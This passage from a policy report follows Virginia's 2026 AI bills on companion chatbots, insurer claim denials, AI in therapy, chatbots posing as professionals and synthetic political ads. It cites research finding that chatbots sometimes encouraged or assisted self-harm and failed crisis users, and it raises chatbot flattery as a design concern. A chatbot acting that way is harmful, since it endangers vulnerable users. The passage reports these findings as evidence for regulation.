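Durant dropped the age check entirely five days later. Her floor substitute, which the Virginia General Assembly dates to February 16, also removed the limited-access mode, parental consent and a general duty of loyalty to users. It added regular notices telling users that they were not talking to a human. The Senate passed this version on February 17, the day of crossover, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). The timing suggests that Durant wanted a bill that could pass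 before the deadline, but it does not show which objection persuaded her.

Axios' *Virginia lawmakers target teen AI chatbot use*, published on the day of the vote, reported that a bill advancing in the General Assembly would keep some companion chatbots from minors and require age verification. That description matches Durant's original bill but not the version the Senate passed.

The House technology committee had another substitute ready on March 2. It stayed close to the Senate's version and did not restore the age check. It would have let the attorney general demand evidence from a company before suing and recover the costs of a case. It would also have slightly widened the exemption for customer service bots, from those businesses use "solely" for that purpose to those they use "primarily" for it.

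| | Introduced, January 23 | Senate committee, February 11 | Passed by Senate, February 17 | House committee, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age verification | For companion chatbots and explicit content | For five restricted features | None | None |
| Rules for minors | No companion chatbots | Parental consent for restricted features | No separate duties | No separate duties |
| Monthly users needed for most duties | 1 million, for general chatbots | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
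| "Not human" pop-ups | None | None | Every 30 minutes | Every 30 minutes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $50,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation, counted daily | $50,000 per violation, counted daily | $50,000 per violation, counted daily |

### What the Senate passed

The version of the bill printed after the February 17 vote applied most of its duties to a "covered entity", an operator whose chatbots have at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. A company had to count users across all its own and its affiliates' chatbots, so it could not avoid these duties by dividing a service among subsidiaries. The bill exempted internal workplace tools, clinical tools used under a clinician's supervision, university research systems and bots used only for customer service. It otherwise defined a chatbot broadly, as any system that generates its own answers and keeps track of a conversation. That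 includes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as well as companion services such as Character.AI.

A covered entity would have needed "reasonable systems and processes" to do three things. The first was to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce that dependence. The second was to keep the chatbot from falsely claiming to be human. The third was to recognise users who expressed suicidal thoughts, planned to harm themselves or showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, and promptly show them a message about crisis services.

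Emotional dependence was the hardest of these to put into practice. The bill's examples included a user who called the chatbot their main source of emotional support, one distressed at the thought of losing it, and "patterns of use" that suggested it had replaced human relationships. A company could recognise the first two from a single message, but it would probably have had to follow a person's behaviour over weeks to find the third. The bill did not explain what the company should do next.

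The bill would also have required a company that learned of an imminent risk of death or serious injury to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police within 24 hours. To identify or locate the person at risk, the company could have used what it already knew about the user or asked the user for more information. If that failed, it would have had to urge the person to seek help and record its efforts. A company that notified the authorities in good faith would generally have been protected from lawsuits over doing so.

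Companies would also have had to report to the attorney general within 15 days of learning that a user had suffered serious harm "arising from interactions with a chatbot". Serious harm meant a death, a suicide attempt, a psychiatric emergency, or an injury that needed medical attention. The report would have given the dates, a short description, the company's reason for linking the incident to its chatbot, and any action the company had taken. Reports would have stayed confidential, but the attorney general could have published statistics from them. Parents and researchers would have learned roughly how often such incidents occurred, but not which product was involved in a particular case.

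The notice rule would have required a permanent on-screen statement that the chatbot was not human. It also required a pop-up with the same message at login, after every 30 minutes of continuous use, whenever the user asked, and whenever the user sought medical, legal or other advice that normally requires a licence. Three hours of continuous use would have produced at least seven pop-ups.

This rule applied to every "operator", with no minimum number of users, but the enforcement section defined a violation as a failure by a "covered entity". A small company would apparently have had a legal duty to show the notices but faced no penalty for ignoring it. The House substitute kept this drafting flaw.

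The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 per violation from a large company, with each day of failing to meet a requirement counting as a separate violation. A company that left out the 30-minute pop-up for 30 days would have faced a maximum penalty of $1.5 million (30 × $50,000). If it also had no system for recognising suicidal users during those 30 days, the maximum would have doubled to $3 million. A court could have imposed less, and the total would apparently not have depended on how many users were affected.

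People harmed by a violation, and the parents of harmed minors, could also have sued to recover their actual losses and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the company had been reckless or grossly negligent. The bill would have overridden any contract term that forced users into private arbitration instead of court.

Apart from that right to sue, the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act treated users of all ages alike. The bill still defined "explicit content" at length, but Durant had removed all the rules that used the term. On the day it passed the bill, the Senate made a change to the definition that had no legal effect, replacing "glorifies or promotes" with "encourages, advocates for, or incites" in the part on suicide and self-injury.

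### How HB 635 differed

Maldonado's bill, HB 635, covered fewer products than SB 796 but placed stricter limits on them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS's August study, compares the two bills. HB 635 applied only to companion chatbots, which it defined as systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It had no minimum number of users, so a start-up would have had the same duties as a large company.

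According to JCOTS, the bill banned companion chatbots for minors if they were *capable* of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use, eating disorders or illegal activity. It also banned those that could offer unsupervised therapy, engage in sexually explicit conversation, or prioritize mirroring the user over the user's safety. The bill's official summary, which PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act* reproduces, describes the ban as protecting any user in Virginia, not just minors.

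The word "capable" set a very high standard, because even a chatbot's developers cannot predict everything it will write. A company could hardly prove that its product would never encourage drug use, so the safest response would have been to shut minors out. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025, which showed that this was commercially possible for at least one company. But a company needs some way of recognising minors to shut them out, which would bring back the need for the age check that Durant dropped.

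HB 635 also required a protocol for suicidal users and the same kinds of notices that Durant later added to SB 796, including the 30-minute pop-up. She may well have borrowed them, since her floor substitute came a week after the House committee had postponed Maldonado's bill. HB 635 had two protections that the Senate-passed bill lacked. It would have barred companies from training their models on a minor's messages without a parent's written consent, and it would have required them to publish an anonymised catalogue of harmful incidents, the results of their safety tests, and quarterly figures such as how often they directed users to mental health services.

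A subcommittee heard HB 635 on February 4. The most detailed account is Citizen Portal's *Virginia subcommittee carries bill on companion chatbots and minors after emotional testimony* (2026), an AI-written summary that gets Maldonado's first name wrong, so its details need some caution. It describes parents, clinicians and advocacy groups asking for quick action. Emily Harrison, speaking for a coalition of parents, described a boy who died by suicide six months after he began talking to chatbots. The Northern Virginia Technology Council objected to the bill's definitions and to private lawsuits, which it thought would make companies restrict more than the law required. The Chamber of Progress, the industry group that also opposed the FAIR AI Act, wanted more study.

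According to the same summary, committee members debated enforcement and age verification. Maldonado was open to amendments but defended a limited right to sue, so that parents would have some recourse if the attorney general chose not to act. The subcommittee voted by voice to carry the bill over to 2027 and refer it to JCOTS, and the full committee agreed on February 9, also by voice vote.

### Whether child safety was a protection

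Citizen Portal reports that Maldonado had checked her AI bills with the attorney general's office and that the substitute for HB 635 was meant to fit the executive order's exemptions. But the child-safety exemption in section 8(b) applies only to the order's proposal to Congress.

The exemption would not clearly have covered either bill, even if federal officials had applied it to the whole order, as some lawyers expected. The case for exempting HB 635 was good because the bill included a ban for minors and limits on training. But its notices and crisis protocol also protected adults, and its reporting rules applied to a company's whole service. The case for the Senate-passed SB 796 was weaker. Durant had met one of the main objections to her bill by removing the age check, but this also removed the best reason for calling it a child-safety law. A federal official challenging the bill could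 have pointed out that its duties were the same for adults and minors.

The White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286 was a further reason for doubt, because that bill also included protections for children. But the White House sent Utah its memo on February 12, three days after Hayes's committee postponed HB 635, so the memo cannot explain that decision. It may have influenced the March decision on SB 796.

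HB 635 was more like Utah's bill than SB 796 was, because it too would have made companies publish safety information. Durant's SB 796 kept its incident reports confidential. If the White House objected to Utah's bill mainly because it forced companies to publish, SB 796 was less likely to draw the same objection, even though it had a weaker claim to be called a child-safety bill.

Like Maldonado, some other states expected the exemption to protect their chatbot laws. JCOTS counted 16 states that had enacted such laws by the end of July and reported that several had focused on minors because of the exemption. The Utah memo did not deter the Virginia Senate, which passed SB 796 five days later.

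Kira Allmann, JCOTS's chief policy analyst, who wrote its chatbot study, later blamed the order for the failure of both bills. In a September podcast interview with Hendrix (2026), *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, she described a "dramatic chilling effect" on AI legislation and listed SB 796 and HB 635 among the bills affected. Allmann works closely with the legislators involved, and Hayes chairs her commission, so she was well placed to know how they explained the session. But she was generalising. She thought probably all the session's AI bills had failed, although HB 797 survived as a study, and she did not describe what happened at either hearing.

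Her explanation fits SB 796 better than HB 635. By February 4, HB 635 had enough unsettled problems to justify a delay even in an ordinary year. SB 796 reached the House without its most disputed provision and with the support of almost the whole Senate, and the House committee had a substitute ready. A week earlier, the committee had postponed another Senate bill explicitly because of the broadband money. The order probably influenced the decision on SB 796, though the technology industry was also asking for a delay.

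### The March 2 hearing

Elizabeth Mitchell of Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill in written testimony published in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). She argued that parents had given their children social media before anyone had made sure it was safe, and that companies were now repeating the mistake with AI. Her examples included cheating on homework and apps that create fake nude images of classmates. SB 796 would have done little about either, but it addressed her concern about chatbots that children mistake for friends or therapists.

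Two technology associations, CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), opposed the bill. Their best argument concerned privacy. SIIA wrote that companies would have to build a psychological profile of every user to detect emotional dependence, which would turn AI assistants into "state-mandated psychological surveillance tools". That is exaggerated, because the bill required only reasonable systems and, contrary to CCIA's claim, did not require companies to keep conversations indefinitely. But companies would have found it hard to detect the "patterns of use" in the definition without some monitoring over time.

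The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit that supported parts of the bill, raised the same concern more mildly. Its representative, Marissa Edmund, asked the committee to make sure that checking for emotional dependence would not require more data collection or conflict with Virginia's privacy law. Avoiding such a conflict was one of Hayes's three tests, so the privacy objection gave his committee a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to Trump.

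The associations' complaint about strict liability was out of date. Durant's original bill imposed it on companies that let minors in without an age check, but the Senate had since removed that provision. A company with reasonable systems would not have broken the law just because its chatbot gave an unexpected answer. SIIA also asked legislators to tie liability to actual harm. The bill already did this for private lawsuits, but the attorney general could have sought penalties without showing that anyone had been hurt.

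CCIA had a fair point about the bill's scope. A proposal about companion chatbots now covered nearly every major AI assistant, including educational tools, which SIIA wanted to exempt. CCIA was less fair when it included customer service bots, since both the Senate and House versions exempted most of them.

Edmund also asked whether the bill was meant to protect minors separately, since it applied to all ages and had no way to distinguish minors from adults. She didn't consider this a defect in itself, but thought it made the emergency rule riskier. For a survivor of domestic violence or an LGBTQ teenager, a police visit could be more dangerous than a hotline referral. She also pointed out that a pop-up would not work on a smart speaker or a toy, and that California had settled on a notice every three hours.

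In defending state authority in February, Stanley did not answer the objections about privacy and scope, which would have applied under any president. Durant's floor substitute had dealt with one privacy problem, the collection of identity documents, but kept the duty to look for emotional dependence.

SIIA ended its testimony by suggesting that the legislature set the bill aside and study the subject between sessions. That morning, the committee continued SB 796 to 2027 by voice vote without adopting the House substitute, and JCOTS received the bill for study.

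### Safer design for everyone

Allmann presented her study on August 5, according to an agenda from JCOTS (2026). She concluded that the risks of chatbots were clear enough to justify legislation, even though the science was still uncertain, and recommended that legislators reintroduce a bill. Hayes had defended waiting as a way to learn from other states. Allmann argued that waiting is also risky, citing the history of social media, in which companies' voluntary promises mostly failed, researchers could not get the data they needed, and legislators delayed while the harm continued. She also acknowledged the risk that a state might enact untested remedies.

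Her evidence was strongest on which chatbots to regulate. Pew Research Center surveys found that 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots but only 9 percent use Character.AI. In a British survey by McStay and Bakir, most teenagers had used an AI companion, and they preferred ChatGPT. A law like HB 635, limited to products marketed as companions, would therefore miss most of the conversations that worry parents. SB 796's broad definition, which CCIA had criticised, was better suited to the problem.

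Companion chatbots seem more dangerous than general ones, however. Allmann cited a test in which researchers posed as teenagers in a mental health emergency. General chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with only 22 percent for companion chatbots. The case for a broad law is that many more children use general chatbots.

She also cited an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use of chatbots. When these users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56 percent of cases and encouraged or assisted it in almost 10 percent. The researchers chose people who had already suffered harm, so these figures do not show how chatbots usually respond, but they are evidence that existing safeguards can fail when users mention suicidal thoughts. This supports the crisis rules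 in both Virginia bills.

Allmann was doubtful about age limits. Companies can estimate a user's age from a face scan, an identity document or the person's online behaviour, but each method requires collecting more information about children, and many children can get around the checks. She also told Hendrix that people do not stop being vulnerable when they turn 18. Adults have also become delusional or suicidal after long conversations with chatbots. She preferred to make the products safer for everyone, and compared this to dropped kerbs, which cities build for wheelchair users but which also help people with pushchairs.

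In the interview, she questioned the notices that both bills relied on. Many users already know that they are talking to a machine, and some find it distressing when a pop-up interrupts an emotional conversation. A supporter of HB 635 had argued in a written comment to the Virginia House of Delegates that telling people a chatbot is not human does not stop them from becoming attached to it. Allmann's study nonetheless recommends a permanent on-screen notice. It also proposes a reminder every two hours to take a break, instead of a pop-up every 30 minutes.

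Most of her other recommendations concern how companies design chatbots. By default, a chatbot would flatter its users less, avoid presenting itself as a person and refuse romantic or sexual conversation. Users who wanted these "intimate functionalities" would have to create an account and turn them on. They would be off by default on minors' accounts, and parents could adjust the settings. Companies would also have to make leaving a conversation as easy as continuing it.

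Allmann's proposal resembles the Senate committee's February 11 substitute without the identity check, so a 15-year-old could open an account as an adult. Pilyoung Kim, who directs the Center for Brain, AI and Child, told Axios that when she tested OpenAI's parental controls with her son, she could bypass them by opening a new account with an older age. The proposal would still protect children who did not go looking for the intimate features, and adults would not have to hand over their documents. Like some of the age checks now in use, it would not stop a determined teenager.

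The recommendations could also fail the tests that Hayes applied in 2026. Allmann wanted companies to file risk assessments and incident reports with the state's behavioural health department, which would write guidance for them. She acknowledged that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, so the state would probably have to pay for that expertise. The study's evidence supports regulating chatbots for all users, but such a law would have a weaker claim to the executive order's child-safety exemption than one written for minors.

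The commission took up the recommendations in October. Thompson (2026), in *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*, reported on October 9 that lawmakers had approved priorities for regulating chatbots that focus on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks. Allmann's study covers all three, but the emphasis on children and parents is closer to the two bills' original aims than to her preference for protecting everyone. Because the commission did not approve a bill, a legislator would still have to decide whom a new law should cover and how to enforce it.

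Its members were more hesitant about age checks. In November they considered SB 237, a bill from Senator Chris Head, one of SB 796's patrons, that would make app stores verify their customers' ages. All Virginia News' *Va. lawmakers consider digital protections for children as app store accountability debate* (2026) reports that they doubted the checks would work, because children can bypass app stores, and worried about the security of the data. They accepted several options as guiding principles but recommended no legislation. The Supreme Court had already declined to block a similar law in Texas, which weakened one argument for waiting, the fear of a lawsuit. Harrison, who had testified for HB 635 in February, was disappointed and told the outlet that Virginia should be leading on the protection of minors, "not punting to see what other states are doing".

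## AI in insurance claims and mental health care

States have long regulated health insurance and professional licences, but neither is on the executive order's list of subjects that Congress should leave to the states. Virginia legislators proposed AI rules for both in 2026. Senator Salim's SB 586 would have covered health insurers. Senator Barbara Favola's SB 269 and Maldonado's companion bill, HB 668, would have covered mainly therapists, and Maldonado's HB 669 would have covered chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. All four failed to become law that year. The General Assembly did pass two laws that session, neither of them an AI bill, that restrict how insurers refuse or reduce payment.

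### How SB 586 became a disclosure bill

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 586* (2026), as Salim introduced it in January, would have barred health insurers from relying exclusively on AI to deny, reduce or alter coverage for medically necessary care. It would also have required every refusal to be reviewed by a doctor or other licensed professional in the relevant specialty who had the authority to reverse the decision and no incentive to confirm it.

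Insurers would also have had to disclose publicly how they used AI on claims, including the algorithms, data and resulting decisions. They would have had to keep records of AI decisions for five years. If they used AI to refuse coverage, they would have had to tell the patient and the doctor. The patient could then have asked the State Corporation Commission, which regulates insurers, for an expedited outside review. Patients could also have sued. The commission could have fined an insurer up to $50,000 per violation, limited its use of AI, ordered compensation, or suspended or revoked its licence.

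The Senate Committee on Commerce and Labor heard the bill on January 26. The main account of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Senate panel debates SB 586 on insurer AI* (2026), is another unreliable AI-written summary that calls the patron "Senator Celine". It reports that Harry Gowanter of the Virginia Society of Rheumatology strongly supported human involvement in appeals and warned that AI-led denials could delay care. Doug Gray of the Virginia Association of Health Plans replied, "We do not make decisions solely on the basis of AI." He said the commission's Bureau of Insurance had already set out its expectations in a 2024 letter, and he objected to the right to sue and the bill's broad definitions. Rebecca Allen of the bureau said insurers had to follow the same laws whatever technology they used, and that they generally kept a human "in the loop" for denials.

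If Gray was right that his members already complied with the ban on AI-only decisions, it would have changed little for them. The committee's substitute, which the Virginia General Assembly dates to February 2, dropped the ban anyway, along with the review by a clinician, the required audits and the new penalties. According to Citizen Portal, committee members also agreed at the hearing to take out the right to sue and the automatic expedited review.

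The remaining provisions would have required insurers to report their use of AI to the Bureau of Insurance, give it documents and software on request, keep records for three years, and notify patients and doctors of refusals that involved AI. Hayes's complaint that many of the AI bills were technically unsound was fair in this case. Insurers would have had to "publicly disclose, if applicable, to the Bureau", which leaves it unclear whether the public would have seen anything. The substitute also defined AI as "a branch of computer science", which is a field of study rather than a tool insurers use on claims.

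The substitute took away patients' right to sue over a breach of the AI rules, but health care providers such as hospitals could still have sued. It put the new duties into an existing law on contracts between insurers and providers, which lets a provider sue over losses caused by a violation. Damages can reach three times the loss if the insurer was grossly negligent and acted wilfully.

The bill was still contentious. The committee approved it by 9 votes to 6, according to PRIA's *Health carriers; use of artificial intelligence, disclosures*. On February 6 the Senate passed it by 22 to 18, reconsidered the vote, and passed it again by 23 to 16. According to VPAP, on the day of the January hearing the same committee had killed a different bill that would have required insurers to disclose their use of AI when they denied a request. That bill would also have excused doctors with high approval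 rates from some of the insurers' checks, so the disclosure requirement may not have been why the committee killed it.

### One refused treatment

Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis needs an infusion, but her insurer's software classifies it as not medically necessary. Existing Virginia law allows her doctor to discuss the case with a physician adviser or a peer at the insurer before the insurer decides.

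Salim's original bill would have required a qualified clinician to review the refusal and the insurer to tell the patient that it had used AI. The patient could have gone to the commission without first completing the insurer's appeal process, and could have sued if the insurer had let the software decide alone.

Under the Senate's version, the insurer would still have had to tell her about the AI and explain how to appeal, but the bill would not have required anyone to look at her file before the refusal. The notice might have encouraged her to appeal, and her doctor could have asked what the software had missed. The reports to the bureau could also have helped settle the disagreement between Gowanter and Gray. Doctors believed software was driving refusals, while insurers denied using it alone to decide claims, and a regulator with access to the records could have checked.

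### Two insurance laws that passed

Democratic Delegate Patrick Hope's HB 481 concerns prior authorisation, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before some treatments. According to PRIA, the law bars an insurer from refusing a request unless a licensed physician has reviewed and approved the refusal. If no physician is available, a pharmacist may review refusals of drugs, a mental health provider may review refusals of mental health care, and a dentist may review refusals of dental care. The rule for drugs took effect in July 2026, and the rule for other services starts in January 2027.

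Many of the bill's supporters were thinking about AI. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB 481, a resident of McLean wrote that "people can get denied care without a human even looking at it". Bruce Silverman, a retired kidney specialist, asked legislators whether they would risk their constituents' lives on "an unproven algorithm established by profiteering insurance companies". Two associations of cancer doctors also supported the bill. Some of the commenters' figures came from Medicare Advantage, private plans within a federal programme that SB 586's disclosure rules excluded. None of the figures showed how often Virginia insurers let software refuse care on its own. Hope's bill required a clinician's approval however often this happened.

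The House passed HB 481 by 97 to 0, the Senate passed it by 39 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 98 to 1, according to VPAP's *Prior authorization; requiring physician review for denial* (2026). The governor approved it in April. Virginia thus enacted much of the human review that the Senate had cut from SB 586, at least for decisions made before treatment. The woman with arthritis will have a clinician's review from 2027, but HB 481 does not require the insurer to tell her whether it also used AI.

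The second law concerns "downcoding", in which an insurer changes the billing code on a claim to one that pays less. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) allows only a person or "an electronic system that reflects correct coding standards" to make that change. The system must consider all the relevant patient data on the claim. The insurer must tell the provider about the change, and a human must decide any dispute. An Arlington resident described the problem as "automatic, AI-driven claim reductions" in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 484*, a bill on the same subject.

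This law sets a standard for the software, which the Senate's version of SB 586 did not, so it would be hard to explain why only the weaker bill put the broadband money at risk. One likely reason the two were treated differently is that a federal official looking for state AI laws would find SB 586 by its title and might never notice this law. The choice of committee may also have mattered. The House sent HB 481 to Labor and Commerce, where Maldonado chaired the subcommittee that heard it, while SB 586 went to Hayes's technology committee and had to pass his three tests.

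### How exposed SB 586 was

On February 23, the technology committee postponed Salim's SB 586 by voice vote because of the broadband money and, Cardinal News reports, suggested a JCOTS study. The bill's own cost was probably not another reason, since the House of Delegates agenda for that morning shows cost estimates for two other Senate bills but none for SB 586.

Hayes had reason to be concerned, because SB 586 by then dealt almost entirely with disclosure, and section 4 of the order targets disclosure rules that may be unconstitutional. The Senate had made the bill easier for insurers to accept but kept the part that most resembled the order's description of an onerous law. Cardinal News still described the bill as a ban on relying exclusively on AI, although the Senate had removed that ban three weeks before Hayes's committee met.

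However, a constitutional challenge would have been difficult. A notice that an insurer used AI to refuse a claim is short and factual, and insurers already report to the bureau. Congress also left insurance regulation mainly to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which would have weakened any argument that SB 586 unlawfully burdened interstate commerce. The duty to disclose "underlying algorithms" was easier to attack because an insurer may use software that its supplier treats as a trade secret, but legislators could have fixed this by deleting a few words.

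The idea behind Salim's original bill also had Republican support. Representative Morgan Griffith, a Republican from Salem, told Cardinal News that a qualified professional should immediately review any AI denial of treatment. He co-sponsors the SECURE Data Act in Congress, which would require companies to disclose when they use AI in consequential decisions. Griffith wanted a national standard, so his support would not necessarily have protected a Virginia law. Insurers were more interested in preserving the use of AI. Two days after the Virginia vote, their national association, AHIP (2026), wrote to Vermont legislators about a bill there and stressed the "important role" that AI can play in reviewing whether care is necessary.

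None of this removed the risk to the broadband money, because the Commerce Department could have listed SB 586 without going to court first.

### SB 269 and HB 668: AI in the therapist's office

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 269* (2026), as Favola introduced it, would have let therapists use AI only for office work and support tasks such as preparing notes. It would have barred AI from communicating with clients therapeutically, making therapeutic decisions, or detecting emotions or mental states. AI could have drafted a treatment plan only if the therapist reviewed and approved it.

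The Senate adopted a looser version, a January 28 substitute that allowed therapists to use AI in therapy itself if they took full responsibility for it. The substitute dropped the ban on detecting emotions and let AI communicate with clients under "provider oversight", a term it did not define. It also kept a definition of "administrative support" that no longer had any use in the bill.

Both versions would have barred any person from offering therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a mental health provider conducted it. The substitute added business entities to this ban, so it would have covered companies selling an "AI therapist". It exempted religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that did not claim to be therapy. The maximum penalty was $10,000, a small sum for a large company, and the bill did not specify whether the limit applied to each client, each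 session or the whole product.

Under the Senate's version, a therapist who used software to record sessions, write notes and suggest diagnoses would have had to explain the software and its purpose to each client and obtain written or digital consent at the first appointment. She could have used a suggested diagnosis only after checking and approving it. The consent rule applied only to sessions that the therapist recorded or transcribed, so a therapist who instead pasted her own notes into a chatbot afterwards would not have needed consent under this rule, although she would still have had to follow the rules on confidential health records.

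If her practice also offered a chatbot that clients could message at night, Favola's original bill would have banned the chatbot from giving therapy. The Senate's version might have allowed this with oversight, but she could not have known whether oversight meant watching the conversation live or reading it the next morning. Neither version would likely have helped someone who confided in ChatGPT without a therapist, as long as OpenAI did not offer it as therapy.

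The Senate passed SB 269 by 39 to 0 on February 3. The next day, a House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to recommend tabling HB 668, according to VPAP's *Mental health service providers; use of artificial intelligence system, civil penalty* (2026), and the bill died in the technology committee. On March 2, that committee continued SB 269 to 2027 by voice vote, according to Virginia House of Delegates records.

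Cost and privacy do not explain the delay well. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget expected the Department of Health Professions, which investigates complaints against practitioners, to handle any extra work with its existing resources. SB 269 also relied on Virginia's existing health privacy rules instead of adding new ones. VPM News quotes patrons who blamed the executive order, but Favola is not among them. The close vote on HB 668 suggests that House members had other doubts.

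SB 269 was less exposed to the order than SB 586. Most of its duties fell on licensed therapists, and the disclosure it required was a conversation between a therapist and a client about the client's own care. The ban on therapy without a provider was riskier because it would have kept some AI products off the market. But it applied equally to unlicensed humans, so it is hard to describe as hostile to AI. Vermont faced the same order, but both chambers of its legislature passed *H.816* (2026), which also sets out permitted and prohibited uses of AI by mental health professionals.

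### HB 669: chatbots without a licence

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 669* (2026), as Maldonado introduced it, would have covered many more professions, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, psychologists, lawyers, engineers, architects, veterinarians and teachers. It would have prohibited the owner or operator of a chatbot from letting it give any advice or information that would be illegal for an unlicensed person to give. Developers that only licensed their technology to others would have been exempt. Anyone harmed by a violation could have sued for damages and legal fees within two years.

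The bill also required a notice that the user was talking to a chatbot, in type no smaller than any other text on the website. An operator could not have used the notice as a defence.

The technology committee's substitute of February 9 was much easier on companies. It applied to a "dedicated" AI system that posed as a licensed professional, gave individual professional advice or otherwise practised without a licence. The bill did not define "dedicated", but the word probably excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT. The substitute required the notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the system for a human, and in some cases the notice would have been a defence.

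If a website's chatbot, called "Nurse Anna", told a man to double his blood pressure medicine and he collapsed, the original bill would have let him sue the website's operator. The substitute ruled out private lawsuits and left enforcement to the attorney general, who would have had to give the operator 30 days' written notice. An operator that fixed the problem and promised in writing not to repeat it would have paid nothing. Otherwise, the attorney general could have sought a court order and up to $7,500 per violation.

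The changes won the technology committee's support for HB 669. On February 2 its subcommittee recommended continuing the bill, but the committee reconsidered it that day, according to VPAP's *Impersonation of certain licensed professionals by chatbot; definitions, notice, civil liability* (2026). A week later the subcommittee backed the substitute 9 to 0, and the full committee backed it 20 to 1 with one abstention. The bill then went to Appropriations, where a subcommittee tabled it 5 to 0 on February 11, the same day the FAIR AI Act was tabled.

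The official history gives no reason. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget had found that the original bill needed no new money, but that version gave the attorney general no enforcement role, and VPAP lists no estimate for the substitute. Members of Appropriations may therefore have worried about the cost of enforcement. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB 669* contains only one submission, from the technology industry group TechNet, so no patients' group or professional association defended the bill there.

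HB 669 was less safe under the order than it looked, because it banned more than impersonation. It also banned individual professional advice from a system that admitted to being a machine, even if the advice was correct. The other kind of law that section 4 singles out is one that forces a company to alter "truthful outputs", and a federal official could have argued that HB 669 did this. The argument is weak, because a licensing law restricts who may give advice and does not require anyone to give a false answer. A version limited to impersonation would have avoided it. Few officials would want to defend a chatbot that pretends to be a nurse, and in the spring the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would make AI companions disclose their lack of professional credentials.

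### What was left for 2027

Maldonado would have to reintroduce HB 668 and HB 669, while the committee had kept SB 586 and SB 269 available for further work. The chatbot priorities Thompson reported in October overlap with Favola's mental health bill but do not cover insurance claims.

On October 13, Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Hayes now expected Virginia to regulate AI in 2027. The same day, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government* (Dickens, 2026) described a report that found the state needed more expertise to write AI laws. This lack of expertise is less of an obstacle for insurance and therapy than for chatbots, because the Bureau of Insurance already examines insurers' conduct and the Department of Health Professions investigates therapists. Neither bill would therefore have required Virginia to create a new regulator.

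## Disclosure of AI in political advertising

The Republican committee for Virginia's 5th Congressional District created and paid for an AI-generated advertisement, WHRO reported on February 20. Jeff Ryer, the chairman of the state Republican Party, told WHRO that AI ads were cheap and fast and could still convey the party's message. He thought this one was "pretty good" and saw nothing objectionable in it, saying, "It's not like they're putting words in other people's mouths."

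Another Republican committee did that in the same month. In *Fact Check* (2026), an article for the website Lead Stories, Sarah Thompson traced a video of Governor Spanberger to the Loudoun County Republican Committee, which had posted it on X. In the video, Spanberger promises, with a sinister smile, never to take people's guns. An AI tool had animated two portrait photographs of her from 2023. Such ads became common nationally during the year. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in that election cycle, and that most carried no disclosure for voters.

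Senator Salim's SB 141 would have required a label on AI political ads. He told WHRO that the bill would not stop all AI ads, but that voters had a right to know when what they were watching was not real. Stanley, the Republican who had dismissed Trump's order, supported the bill, asking, "If we can't be honest with the voter then why are we doing this?" He said AI could already manipulate his likeness to fit someone else's message, and that people would soon be unable to tell the difference.

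### What SB 141 required

The version that passed the Senate was a committee substitute of February 10, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2026). It covered print, radio, television and online messages that met three conditions:

- The message referred to a clearly identified candidate.
- It appeared within 60 days of an election for the office that the candidate was seeking, and was aimed at the voters in that election.
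- Someone had spent money on it, or provided services or anything else of value.

The ad's sponsor had to add the label. The sponsor could be a candidate, a party committee, a political action committee or anyone else who bought the ad. Individuals acting on their own initiative were exempt if their spending stayed within a limit of $1,000 per election cycle for statewide races or $200 for others.

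The bill would have required a label only on ads that contained "synthetic media", defined as a recording of a real event altered enough to change its meaning fundamentally, or an image, sound or video generated from scratch. Either kind counted only if a reasonable person would be likely to mistake it for a recording of something that happened, so a cartoon made with AI would not have needed a label.

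The label had to state that the message "contains synthetic media", either altered from its source or artificially generated, and that it "may present conduct or speech that did not occur". The bill would have allowed sponsors to convey the same information in different words. In video and audio ads, the statement had to come at the beginning, and again at the end if the ad ran more than five minutes. In electronic print ads, its text could be as small as seven points, which is hard to read on a phone. However, the bill also required the statement to be conspicuous and required the State Board of Elections to set standards for that.

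Satire and parody were exempt. So were ads that federal candidates paid for in their own races, unless they also urged a vote for or against a candidate for state or local office. Broadcasters, internet providers and online platforms would not have been liable for carrying an unlabelled ad, but media outlets would have had to check the identity of whoever submitted one and keep the proof for a year.

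The State Board could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $25,000 after a public hearing, and repeated broadcasts of the same ad could not have raised the total above that amount. A wilful violation would have been a Class 1 misdemeanour, which carries up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. Any registered voter who received an unlabelled ad could also have asked a court to stop it, and the court would have had to hear that case before all other business. A voter who won could have recovered legal fees but not damages.

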